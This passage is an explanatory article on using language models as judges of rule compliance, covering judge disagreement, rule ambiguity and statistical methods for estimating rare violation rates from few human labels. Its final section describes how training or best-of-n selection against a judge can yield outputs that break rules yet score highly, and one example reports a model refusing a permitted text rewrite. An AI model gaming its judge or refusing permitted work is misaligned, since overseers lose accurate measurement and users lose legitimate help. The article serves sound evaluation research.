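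The Tempe crash would have been near the limits of the standard, which requires cars to brake for pedestrians in darkness and at up to 45 mph, the SUV's speed as it approached Herzberg. But the adult mannequin represents a person on foot, and Herzberg was pushing a bicycle. The software classified her as a bicycle, among other things.

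## How well do language models judge whether a written rule was followed?

Developers usually state requirements for a language model's writing in ordinary sentences and have an LLM judge apply them. Testers have no stand-in for harmful advice comparable to the mannequin they can use for a pedestrian. How well an LLM judge works depends on the rule as well as the judge, because people who read the same rule carefully can disagree about what it forbids.

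### From a rule to a score

The developer starts with a rule or a rubric (a list of criteria, often with points attached). A program combines the rule or rubric, the user's request, the output being judged and instructions on how to answer into a prompt, and sends it to the judge. The judge usually writes some reasoning and then a verdict, which a few lines of code extract.

A model can give its verdict in several forms. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, which tests safety judgments, collects it as a yes or no, as a score from 1 to 10 with a cutoff at 5.5, and as the probability the model assigns to an answer, with a cutoff at 0.5. Other judges see two outputs and pick the better one. To score a whole system, the developer computes the share of its outputs that pass, the share of the available points they earn, or the share of comparisons they win.

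The wording of the prompt can change the result considerably. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave two models 102 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. One model chose the labelled answer in 82% of pairs with a neutral instruction, but in only 59% of the same pairs with a stricter one, counting ties as misses. The other model's rate fell from 87% to 79%. Usami and colleagues therefore define a judge as the combination of model, prompt template, rubric, settings and surrounding software, and treat a change to any of these as a new judge.

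The wording of the rule matters too. Suppose a pharmacy instructs its chatbot, "Do not give advice about doses." A customer asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. The chatbot replies that, according to the packet of 200 mg tablets, adults can take one or two up to three times a day, and that a pharmacist can help if the customer takes other medicines. One careful reader marks this as a violation because the customer asked how much to take and received an answer. Another passes it because the chatbot repeated information from the packet rather than giving advice, and referred the customer to a pharmacist for anything specific to them.

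Neither reader has made a mistake. An LLM judge that must answer yes or no will pick one of these readings, and the pass rate will not show that there was another. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this problem and distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has more than one meaning, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is fuzzy. "Advice" is ambiguous in the pharmacy's rule, while a rule to keep replies "short" would be vague. The paper warns that when a verdict is forced, the model decides the hard case, but the decision appears to follow from the rubric.

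### Agreement with people

LLM judges became popular after a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4, then the strongest available model, and human experts chose between pairs of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. The LLM judges favoured longer answers and answers in a particular position, usually the first. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still validate judges in much the same way.

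OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using criteria that physicians wrote for answers to health questions. GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the criteria, and physicians also judged some of them. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), examines what agreement between LLM judges and humans proves. It takes its terms from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure abstract concepts such as intelligence. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures the concept it is meant to capture. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid. Researchers have mostly defended LLM judges by showing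 that the judges' scores correlate with human scores, which is evidence of validity only if the human scores are valid.

Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that LLM judges and human raters are often given the same criteria. In SummEval, a widely used benchmark of article summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5, defined as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatically correct. Of three later papers that tested LLM judges on this benchmark, one used the same definition but added irrelevant material, another wrote its own, and the third gave none. The papers also used different scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. A correlation between LLM and human scores does not show that both measured the same thing.

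People's preferences also depend partly on features that have little to do with quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors that could read only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. In RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Usami and colleagues used, choosing the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge could therefore reach much of its agreement with these benchmarks without assessing the content. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the MT-Bench result is a flaw in the data or whether voters preferred longer answers.

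### Testing a judge against itself

A judge's consistency can be tested without any human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduce a test called SAGE, which uses 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. Two measures summarise them:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which the result changes when the answers swap places.
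- Total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no such ranking.

In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from one model, so they are closer in quality. The same is true when a developer uses a judge to select or train on a model's outputs. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, still gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

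Human annotators did no better. On complex tasks, they had an instability of 0.332, so their preference for about one pair in three depended on the order. At least 6.5 of their 30 verdicts per question would have had to change to produce a consistent ranking. If reference labels are this unstable, some of a judge's apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

SAGE cannot detect a judge that is consistently wrong. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures. Feng and colleagues respond that, across 13 models, the more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate on two benchmarks with human-checked answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. This supports using SAGE to compare ordinary models, but a good SAGE score can't show that a particular judge is accurate.

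They attribute much of the inconsistency to what they call situational preference, in which the judge uses different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write its own rubric before comparing answers, instability fell by 16.1%. A fixed rule therefore seems to help consistency, even when the judge writes it.

### Does the verdict change when it should?

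Chen and colleagues test validity more directly, by editing a text in a way that should change the verdict and checking whether it does. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. One kind of edit widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Another made it more certain, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". Control edits changed only the formatting, word order or formality, and should not have changed the verdict.

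Three human annotators labelled all 478 pairs without knowing which sentence was the original, so that the models would be tested against human judgments of which edits mattered rather than another model's. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits intended to matter and 96 of the 190 controls. They dropped every control that added length because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed the claim.

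Each of the seven judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers chose cutoffs that kept each judge's verdict the same for at least 90% of the control edits. On average, the verdicts correctly stayed the same for 94.5% of the control edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Judges detected a strengthened quantifier, such as "some" becoming "all", 44.5% of the time and a removed hedge only 21% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9%.

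All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current ones may do better. The method also counts an edit as missed if the judge's grade fell but did not cross the cutoff. The result still matters for a rule such as "do not overstate medical evidence". Changing "this drug may reduce the risk" to "this drug reduces the risk" can violate that rule, and a judge with a good record of ignoring irrelevant changes may ignore this one too.

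### Three judges and one specification

OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, is a long document with principles, specific rules and worked examples. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three language models received the complete document and labeled each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled 48.1% of the responses non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of responses.

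These percentages look better than they are, because judges who flagged responses at random would also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges' average agreement was 0.72. Together they flagged 40% of responses, so by chance two judges would both flag a response with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both pass it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a total of 0.52. This gives κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues report and describe as moderate.

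Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter than o3 overall, but that explains only part of their disagreement. The two differed on about 32.5% of responses. Given their flag rates, Claude must have flagged and o3 passed about 22.5% of all responses, while o3 flagged and Claude passed about 10%. Adjusting one judge's strictness would therefore not make their judgments match.

Two examples suggest why judge models disagree. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied one. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because leaving out two established theories made it less factual. Another user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal under a principle that lets the assistant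 push back politely, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it because the specification allows users to have their own text transformed.

Zhang and colleagues generated the requests to force a trade-off between two values, so judges would probably agree more often about everyday requests. On the hardest requests, where the five OpenAI models' answers differed most, the violation rate depended heavily on how the judges' verdicts were combined. By majority vote, the judges found that all five models broke the specification in 9.7% of cases, but the figure rose to 49.4% if one judge's flag was enough.

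### Vague rules and weak judges

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the judges' explanations that most of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the text, not from oversight. The explanations are weak evidence for this, because a judge that has misapplied a clear rule can still write a plausible explanation. Comparing the judges with careful human readers separates the two causes better. If experts with the same text and enough time disagree, the rule is at least partly responsible. If they agree with each other and the judge differs, the judge is probably wrong.

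*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares LLM judges with human examiners on essays from the Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers from the same materials. Where the grading rules prescribed how to mark, all 29 graders agreed by the study's measure. Where the rules did not specify this, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another way, and both interpretations were coherent. Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's marks. Larger and more expensive models showed the same pattern.

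The human examiners disagreed here because of a gap in the rules. The LLM judges nearly agreed, so a developer who looked only at their judgments could have concluded that the rules were clear. A developer who chose the judge that best matched the panel would have adopted the majority's interpretation without deciding to. However, only one examiner dissented, and 15 answers are too few to show how often this happens.

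*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether making a vague rule more detailed helps models agree on how to apply it. The models classified requirements by whether a program could decide them, and only the instructions changed between tests. Rewriting the definition of "decidable" as a procedure changed which requirements a model called decidable, but the models disagreed as much as before. A much longer version, with a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples, increased agreement.

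The added detail did not make the agreed answers reliable. The researchers wrote two sets of worked examples, both correct, and put them into otherwise identical instructions. When the models agreed, they were right 76% of the time with one set and 58% with the other. Without the added detail, they agreed less often but were right about 89% of the time when they did. The easiest cases probably account for some of that 89%, since models agree on those without help. The 18-point gap between the two sets of examples is harder to dismiss, and a rubric author who checks only whether judges agree would not notice it. The extra detail brought no benefit for practical rules about the behaviour of AI agents.

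Judges also make many mistakes when the question has a definite answer that doesn't depend on interpreting a rule. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), 17 models judged answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and their majority vote was wrong on 23% of the items. On HaluEval, where the judges look for made-up statements, the majority vote of six models was wrong on 19%.

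Developers can check the text of a rule before they choose a judge. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a rule's ambiguity by how much raters with different viewpoints disagree when they apply it to concrete cases. It also describes how to generate cases that comply with one version of a rule and violate another. The ibuprofen reply would be such a case if the pharmacy changed its rule to "Do not state any amount of medicine to take, even from a label". A judge would then be wrong to pass the reply. The new rule is clearer, but it would stop the chatbot from reading out the dose on a packet to a customer with poor eyesight. Someone at the pharmacy has to decide whether that is acceptable, because a more accurate judge would not settle the question.

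### Judging safety research

Some judgments require expertise that no rubric fully captures. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones, an ability that would matter if AI systems took over part of that research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers, guided by a rubric, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

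Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. After the discussions, the rate was 68%, counting only judgments that the researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

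Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, at 60%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. All the other models scored within that range. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The models also focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told them not to. According to the *TASTE* announcement, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. This failure to follow a written instruction is separate from any lack of expertise.

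One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. Someone replying for the project agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The labels also record what a few researchers preferred, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Baig and colleagues write in the announcement that future models could close the gap with researchers, partly because Fable 5 did better on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

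### The case for LLM judges

The most practical argument for using language models as judges is that they are faster and cheaper than people. In a timing study by Feng and colleagues, graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two similar answers. At that speed, one person would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to compare all 9,750 pairs in the hard version of SAGE once. A language model can do it in an afternoon and repeat it whenever the developer changes the system. Chehbouni and colleagues quote earlier findings that GPT-4 was cheaper than workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and that ChatGPT may be a better annotator than those workers.

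Defenders can also point out that human judgment is a poor standard for comparison, because annotators contradict themselves, misread long answers and apply their own criteria. An LLM judge can apply the same prompt to every output, including the many that nobody would otherwise read. On tasks such as those in MT-Bench and HealthBench, its verdicts match a person's about as well as another person's would. Statisticians can also use a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge errs and correct an average score accordingly.

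This case is strongest when a developer wants to know which of two systems gives better answers on average. Many of the judge's errors then cancel out, as long as it makes them equally often for both systems. But a safety rule has to hold for individual outputs, so correctly judging thousands of harmless outputs does not make up for passing a dangerous one.

### Rare violations

When violations are rare, agreement statistics can rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose three judges examine 10,000 outputs, 100 of which break a rule.

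| Judge | Violations caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Agreement with correct labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 50 | 0 | 99.5% | 0.66 |
| Cautious | 95 | 198 | 98.0% | 0.48 |

The cautious judge ranks last on simple agreement, behind a judge that never flags anything. Kappa gives the judge that never flags anything a score of zero, but it still ranks the lenient judge above the cautious one because it counts misses and false alarms as equally bad. The lenient judge misses 50% of the violations, compared with 5% for the cautious one. If violations are serious and a person can review 293 flagged outputs, the cautious judge is better. Developers therefore need separate figures for misses and false alarms.

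A judge can also do well on average but poorly on one kind of case. Usami and colleagues tested another judge on 485 pairs from several categories. It passed their overall threshold of 75%, but chose the labelled answer in only 58 (38%) of the 154 pairs that tested whether an answer followed a precise instruction. This category is the closest to checking compliance with a rule. To pass overall, the judge must have been right on more than nine in ten of the remaining pairs.

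A test on randomly chosen outputs may contain too few violations to show that a judge misses some of them. If 1% of outputs break the rule, a sample of 500 contains about five violations. A judge that misses one violation in five has about a 33% chance of catching all five (0.8 to the fifth power) and appearing perfect. Testers can add violations deliberately, as *CASE-Bench* does by giving each of 450 harmful-looking queries both a safe and an unsafe context. This gives them enough cases to estimate how often a judge misses a violation, as long as the added violations resemble those that real users and models produce.

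## How much can a limited number of human labels guarantee?

A judge that makes mistakes is still useful if people know how often it makes them. They can estimate this by labeling a small random sample of the outputs the judge has examined, for example 1,000 out of 100,000, and treating their own labels as correct. Several statistical methods combine the judge's verdicts with the human labels, each with a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. How much the labels can guarantee depends heavily on how rare violations are.

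### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose a judge flags 6% of a chatbot's outputs as violations. Two figures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of compliant outputs that it passes, or one minus the false alarm rate. The flagged outputs are the violations it caught plus the compliant outputs it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

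Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If a judge flags 6% of cases and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or 3.9%. With a specificity of 0.95, it is 0.01 / 0.75, or 1.3%.

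Because most outputs are compliant, a two-point difference in specificity changes the estimated violation rate by a factor of three. At a specificity of 0.95, false alarms account for almost 5 of the 6 percentage points flagged. At 0.94, they account for all 6, so the estimated rate is zero.

It takes many labels to tell 0.97 from 0.95. If people label 300 compliant outputs and the judge passes 97% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points either way. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

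[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here θ is the true rate, p is the flagged rate among n outputs, q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled violations and labelled compliant outputs. With 100 labelled violations, 300 labelled compliant outputs and a very large n, the estimate is 3.9% plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 97% of the estimate's variance.

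The problem gets worse as violations become rarer. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and we want to estimate it to within 0.05 percentage points. Measuring this judge's specificity precisely enough would require about 750,000 labelled compliant outputs. Without the judge, we would need people to label only about 15,000 random outputs.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than using the same labels to estimate the violation rate directly. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, the correction is better only when the violation rate is between about 6% and 94%. If both are 0.99, the rate must be above about 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much cheaper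 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity takes many labels, because people must also check outputs that the judge didn't flag to find the violations it missed. If 1% of outputs are violations, people must label about 10,000 random outputs to find 100 violations.

### Adding a human correction to the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. The estimate is:

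**judge's average on many cases + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on a few**

If the judge flags too much, the second term is negative and brings the estimate down by the right amount on average. With N cases that only the judge has seen and n that people have also labelled, the variance is:

Var(judge's verdict)/N + Var(human label − judge's verdict)/n

For example, suppose the judge flags 6.0% of 100,000 outputs, and people label another 1,000 chosen at random and find 45 violations. The judge flags 36 of those violations and 36 compliant outputs, for a total of 72, or 7.2% of the sample. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (45 − 72)/1,000, or −2.7 percentage points, so the estimated violation rate is 6.0 − 2.7 = 3.3%.

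| Method | Estimated violation rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.0% | ±0.1 |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 4.5% | ±1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.3% | ±1.3 |
| The same, with the judge at half weight | 3.9% | ±1.0 |

The estimate from the judge alone has a tiny margin of error because the judge evaluated so many outputs, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Prediction-powered inference removes the resulting bias, but here it is no more precise than the human labels alone. The judge made 45 mistakes (9 misses and 36 false alarms) in a sample with 45 violations, so the differences between the human and judge labels vary as much as the human labels do. When violations are rare, the basic version of the method helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes than there are violations.

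*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by using the data to choose how much weight to give the judge. The judge flagged 7.2% of the labelled sample but 6.0% of the other outputs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more violations than usual. At full weight, this difference lowers the human estimate of 4.5% by 1.2 points. At half weight, which is close to the best choice here, the estimate falls by 0.6 points, and the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 1,600 would be without the judge.

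### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on this saving. A model's score is the share of its outputs that comply, and the judge's agreement rate is the share of its verdicts that match the human labels. If the agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than twice as many, however many outputs the judge examines.

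The proof has two parts. They first show that the labels can become more informative by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They then show that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the stated condition. When violations are rare, a short calculation shows why. In that case ρ² is roughly the share of violations that the judge catches multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are violations, then:

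misses + false alarms ≥ misses + violations caught

So at most half of the flags are correct. Even a judge that catches every violation then has a ρ² of at most about one half, which limits the factor to about 2. In the worked example, the judge catches 80% of violations and half of its flags are correct, so ρ² is about 0.4 and the factor is about 1.6.

In experiments on MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below two. Dorner and colleagues also describe how uncorrected scores can mislead. For example, a judge might mark yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, when every model it marks is right whenever the judge is. A better model then disagrees with the judge more often, because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge got wrong. As a result, the judge ranks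 the models in reverse order.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The limit also applies only when people label outputs chosen uniformly at random. In the worked example, they could instead label about 250 flagged outputs and 750 unflagged ones, and weight the results by how common each group is. Those 1,000 labels would be as informative as about 2,500 random ones, because people would see many more of the outputs whose status is most uncertain.

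People can also focus on checking the verdicts most likely to be wrong. Ba and colleagues rank the decisions of a panel of judges by risk, without using any labels. On MMLU, the panel was wrong on 6% of the decisions in the half ranked safest, compared with 23% of all decisions. The ranking helps people decide what to review, but it gives no upper limit on the errors in the decisions they don't review.

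### When only bounds on the judge's error are available

Sometimes a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known only to within a range. Suppose the judge flags 6% of outputs, its sensitivity is between 0.7 and 0.9, and its specificity is between 0.95 and 0.97. Putting the extremes into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true rate between 1.2% and 4.5%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines such ranges with a small human-labelled sample. Its method finds the violation rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only values within the ranges. This prevents a small, unlucky sample from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. A version that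 lets the judge's error rates vary with its confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These reductions are roughly what 10% and 40% more labels would achieve.

In practice, Shen and colleagues calculate the ranges as 75% credible intervals from the same human labels. Such an interval misses the true value about one time in four, and a wrong range can bias the result in a way that more data does not correct. When violations are rare, the range for the false alarm rate matters most. At a violation rate of 1%, an error in that range biases the result about 99 times as much as an equal error in the range for sensitivity.

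*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes another method, which needs no human labels. It compares the verdicts of several models, and works only if the models' errors are independent among cases with the same true answer and the same observed features.

### What it takes to certify one in 10,000

Safety requirements often call for a rate so low that auditors expect to find no violations at all. If the true rate is θ, the probability of finding none in n random audits is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives:

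**θ ≈ 3/n**

To be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, auditors need about 30,000 labels with no violations. At two minutes per label, that takes 1,000 hours. If they find one violation, they need about 47,000 labels in total to support the same limit.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Usami and colleagues applied a more exact version to a judge that never preferred either of two identical answers in 102 trials, and got an upper limit of 2.9% on how often it would. They warn that such a limit assumes the trials are independent and equally likely to fail. A thousand slight variations on one request provide much less evidence than a thousand separate requests.

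An LLM judge does little to reduce the number of human labels needed. Even if software blocks every output the judge flags, there is still some chance that the judge passes a violation, so auditors have to check outputs it passed. They still need to check about 30,000 of them, because the judge gave all of these outputs the same verdict, which can't help auditors choose among them.

### Choosing a threshold that limits misses

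Conformal risk control uses human labels to set a judge's threshold so that the judge's average error stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the general method. For example, a developer might have a judge that scores each output from 0 to 1, with higher scores for likelier violations, and want it to miss at most 5% of violations.

1. People collect 99 violations, and the judge scores them.
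2. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and flags everything at or above it.

If the next violation is like the first 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The judge misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, so the probability of a miss is 5%.

For other kinds of error, the developer defines a loss between 0 and some maximum B for each case, and a limit α on the average loss. The rule is to choose the least strict threshold for which:

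(total loss on the n labelled cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B treats the next case as if it were the worst possible. In the example, the judge misses four of the 99 violations, and (4 + 1)/100 is exactly 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of a gut polyp's pixels that a model could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

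The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the limit applies to an average over possible sets of labelled cases as well as over new cases. A developer has only one set, and the threshold it produces may miss more violations than the limit allows. With 99 labelled violations, roughly one set in ten would produce a threshold that misses more than 8% of violations.

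The same rule can limit the share of all outputs that are violations the judge misses. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 labelled outputs and flags everything if it has fewer. This is a third of the number the zero-failure bound needs, because the rule limits only an average, without 95% confidence.

The guarantee also requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. This holds if the loss counts only misses, since flagging more outputs can't create more of them. But a stricter threshold can increase a loss that also counts false alarms, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for such losses: the average loss may exceed the limit, by an amount that shrinks as the number of labelled cases grows.

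The most important condition is exchangeability, which means that the labelled cases and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. The argument about 100 equally likely places depends on it. If testers wrote the 99 violations and the next comes from a real user, the new violation may be much more likely to land among the lowest five. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that real data may violate the condition.

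### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

Some methods tolerate a change in how common violations are. The judge discussed earlier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. If people label a sample when 4% of outputs are violations, the average difference between human and judge labels is −2.1 points, which prediction-powered inference uses as its correction. If the violation rate then rises to 20%, the judge flags 18.4% of outputs. Prediction-powered inference with the old correction gives 16.3%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives the correct 20%. Lee and colleagues show that this holds in general, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

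These error rates often change, however, because some violations are harder to recognise than others. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two models to estimate how many labels were wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. For the half of the collection that does not come from the original ImageNet, the corrected estimate ranged from 42% to 87%, depending on which of four other image sets supplied the models' error rates. The estimate was 48% when the error rates were measured against human labels.

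A judge can also be better at assessing one system than another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 13 points behind. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the formula put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points. Results from a labeled sample for one version of a chatbot may therefore not apply to the next.

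The danger is greater if the developer trains the chatbot to satisfy the judge, because that training can lower the judge's sensitivity. If 4% of outputs are still violations after training but the sensitivity has fallen from 0.80 to 0.20, the judge flags 3.7% of outputs, and the formula with the old sensitivity gives an estimated violation rate of only 0.9%. A new random sample of labels would reveal the error, but the developer needs a new sample after every round of training.

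Developers can also undermine the guarantee by adjusting the judge with the same labels they use to measure its errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the predictions to be independent of the labelled data. If a developer tries 20 prompts and keeps the one that best matches the human labels, the judge will look better on those labels than it is. The developer should measure its errors on labels that weren't used to choose the prompt.

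### When people are wrong or disagree

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Neither is possible for cases that no human can label reliably, as is often true of deception.

Wrong labels matter most when a system is nearly always right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' apparent errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. Correcting the labels in the ImageNet half of the collection raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%.

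Labelling errors also distort estimates of rare violations. If annotators wrongly mark one compliant output in 200 as a violation, a system that never breaks the rule will appear to break it 0.5% of the time. A second reviewer can check the few outputs marked as violations, but overlooked violations are much harder to find. If annotators recognise only 80% of violations, 30,000 audits without a recorded violation support an upper limit on the violation rate of 1.25 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

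Disagreement between raters is a different problem, because more than one label may be reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where the rater picks one option, with response sets, where the rater selects every option that seems reasonable. With a response set, a rater who thinks a rule can be read either way can select both "yes" and "no".

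A forced choice hides this information. If 30% of raters say that an output breaks a rule, those raters may be sure that it does and the rest sure that it doesn't. Or all of the raters may think that both answers are defensible, and 30% happened to pick "yes". Response sets distinguish these cases, because raters select both options only in the second.

Letting raters select both options also shows how much a measured rate depends on interpretation. Suppose raters examine 1,000 outputs and mark 30 as only "violation", 20 as both "violation" and "compliant", and 950 as only "compliant". The violation rate is 3% if the 20 ambiguous outputs don't count as violations and 5% if they do. A judge that flags those 50 outputs makes 20 false alarms by the first count and none by the second.

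## What happens when a system is trained to satisfy its judge?

Guarantees based on human labels hold only for outputs like the labelled ones. Training a system to satisfy its judge changes the system's outputs, so a judge that was accurate on ordinary outputs can be wrong about most of the new ones.

### Picking the best of a thousand

The simplest kind of optimisation pressure is best-of-n selection, in which a system writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 breaks a rule yet gets the judge's top score, which no compliant output reaches. People who label 500 random outputs have a 61% chance of finding no such violation. But if the developer picks the best of 1,000, the winner breaks the rule whenever at least one of the 1,000 does, and the probability of that is:

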